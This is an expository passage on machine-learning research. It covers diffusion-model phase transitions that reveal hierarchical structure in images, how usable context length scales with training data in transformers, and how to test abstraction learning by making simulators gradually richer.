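A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise from them. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) studied what happens when one adds some noise to an image and the model then removes it. They worked out the answer for the Random Hierarchy Model, where belief propagation gives the best possible reconstruction.

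Suppose there are $v$ symbols at each level, and each has $m$ possible expansions of length $s$. Let $p$ be the probability that the ideal observer gives to the correct symbol at one level. Averaging over the possible rules, and using only information from below, the probability one level higher is approximately

$$p' = \frac{q + r f\,(1-q)}{q + f\,(1-q)},$$

where $q = p^s$ is the probability that all $s$ symbols in an expansion are correct, $f = m/v^{s-1}$ is the share of possible expansions that the grammar allows, and $r = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ is the share of the other allowed expansions that belong to the same higher symbol. With $v=32$, $m=8$ and $s=2$, only a quarter of all pairs are allowed, so a symbol's neighbour often reveals an error. If $p$ is 0.35 for the visible symbols, it rises to 0.97 after ten levels. If $p$ starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.03, which is no better than guessing. The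 threshold is about 0.29. As noise increases, the class at the top of the tree should therefore vanish suddenly, while the visible symbols change gradually. This sudden change occurs only if $sf < 1$, because otherwise errors spread up the tree faster than neighbours can correct them.

To test this, Sclocchi and colleagues added noise to 10,000 ImageNet photographs and used a diffusion model to remove it. They passed each original and its regenerated version through an image classifier and compared the activations. Similarity in the final layer dropped sharply about halfway through the noising process, which indicates a change of class. The early layers changed smoothly, and after the transition they were more similar than any other layers. The new image could therefore contain parts of the old one. In one case, a dog turned into a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

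Data that fall into separate clusters with no hierarchy can also produce a sudden change of class, so such a change is not strong evidence of a hierarchy. The survival of low-level features is more distinctive of a hierarchy, and Sclocchi and colleagues report that models made of clusters don't reproduce it. But the theory matches the real data only qualitatively. It didn't predict that the transition would come halfway, and the classifier's layers are only a stand-in for the hidden levels.

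A follow-up tested whether distant parts of an image change together. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports results for 344 photographs, each regenerated 128 times at each noise level. About 60% to 70% of the way through the noising process, around the point where the image's class changed, correlations between the changes extended across the whole image. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that earlier studies of non-hierarchical data found no such growth in the range of correlations. This strengthens the case that images have some kind of hierarchy, though it doesn't establish that the levels match human concepts.

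### Predicting how much context a network can use

Cagnetta and Wyart derived a more quantitative prediction. Suppose the correlation between symbols $t$ places apart falls as $t^{-\beta}$. In a training set of $P$ examples, chance alone produces correlations of about $P^{-1/2}$, so a network can detect a real correlation only if it is larger than that. The longest context it can use should therefore grow as

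$$t^* \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

For characters in Shakespeare's plays, $\beta$ is about 1.4, so doubling the usable context should take about seven times as much text. The researchers trained transformers with different context lengths and found that the training-set size at which each network's error stopped falling grew with context length as predicted. They found the same for Wikipedia articles.

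With the toy grammar, Cagnetta and Wyart could also check which hidden symbols convolutional networks represented, and they found that the networks represented higher-level symbols as the training set grew. They couldn't make the same check on real text, because nobody has a definitive list of its hidden symbols.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues extended the prediction to tokens without needing the toy grammar. They also measured an exponent $\gamma$, which describes how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as context grows. If more data helps mainly by lengthening the usable context, the network's avoidable error should fall as $P^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = \gamma/(2\beta)$.

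| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted $\alpha$ | Data needed to halve the avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times as much |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140 times as much |

Transformers trained from scratch on each text followed the predicted slopes closely. The test isn't completely independent, because the researchers estimated $\gamma$ from the errors of trained networks. Several architectures gave consistent values, though, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The results cover usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those of current commercial models.

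This is the most precise transfer of an idea from a simulated world to real data, but it is only indirect evidence about abstractions. The formula concerns the range of correlations that a network can detect and doesn't require the network to represent any particular hidden variable, so a correct prediction about an error curve can't show which hidden variables the network has learned. The toy model in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) also accounts for the slow fall in uncertainty. In that model, uncertainty keeps falling because a longer context reveals more about which grammar generated the text.

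### Moving through richer simulators

One proposal for closing the gap between simulated and real data is to start with a simple environment, such as an Atari game, and build up gradually to simulators that resemble the real world. At each step, researchers would try to predict which abstractions a learner will acquire. But a richer simulator usually differs from the previous one in many ways, so if the learner fails to recover the known abstractions, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure.

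It would be better to change one property at a time, keeping the known variables, the accepted relabellings, the learner, the readout and the controls the same, and to write down a prediction before each step. The robot arm already provides steps that change only how the images look. The next step could correlate two factors, as Träuble and colleagues did, without changing how any image looks. Later steps could make some objects rare, add factors that aren't on the list, or make the learner predict over longer distances.

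The number of training examples should not stay the same. When a network learns to predict the last symbol in the Random Hierarchy Model, the number of examples it needs to use the structure up to level $\ell$ is roughly

$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-m/v^{s-1}}.$$

With 32 symbols and eight expansions of length two, the theory requires about 22,000 examples for the second level and 1.4 million for the third. An experimenter who added a third level but kept 100,000 examples would see a failure caused entirely by a lack of data. The ratio of the training set size to the amount the theory requires should stay fixed.

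Some properties also need to be tested together. A learner can use pairs of images that differ in one factor to separate correlated factors, but such pairs are harder to find when unlisted factors also vary. A method that handles correlations and unlisted factors when each occurs alone could therefore fail when both are present.

The last step should be a physical system that the experimenter controls, like the robot arm, so that the right answers are still known. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, as Yang and Yang did when they simplified photographs one property at a time until the object models worked. If recovery fails after a property is added to a simulation and succeeds after the same property is removed from real images, that property is very likely the cause of the failure.
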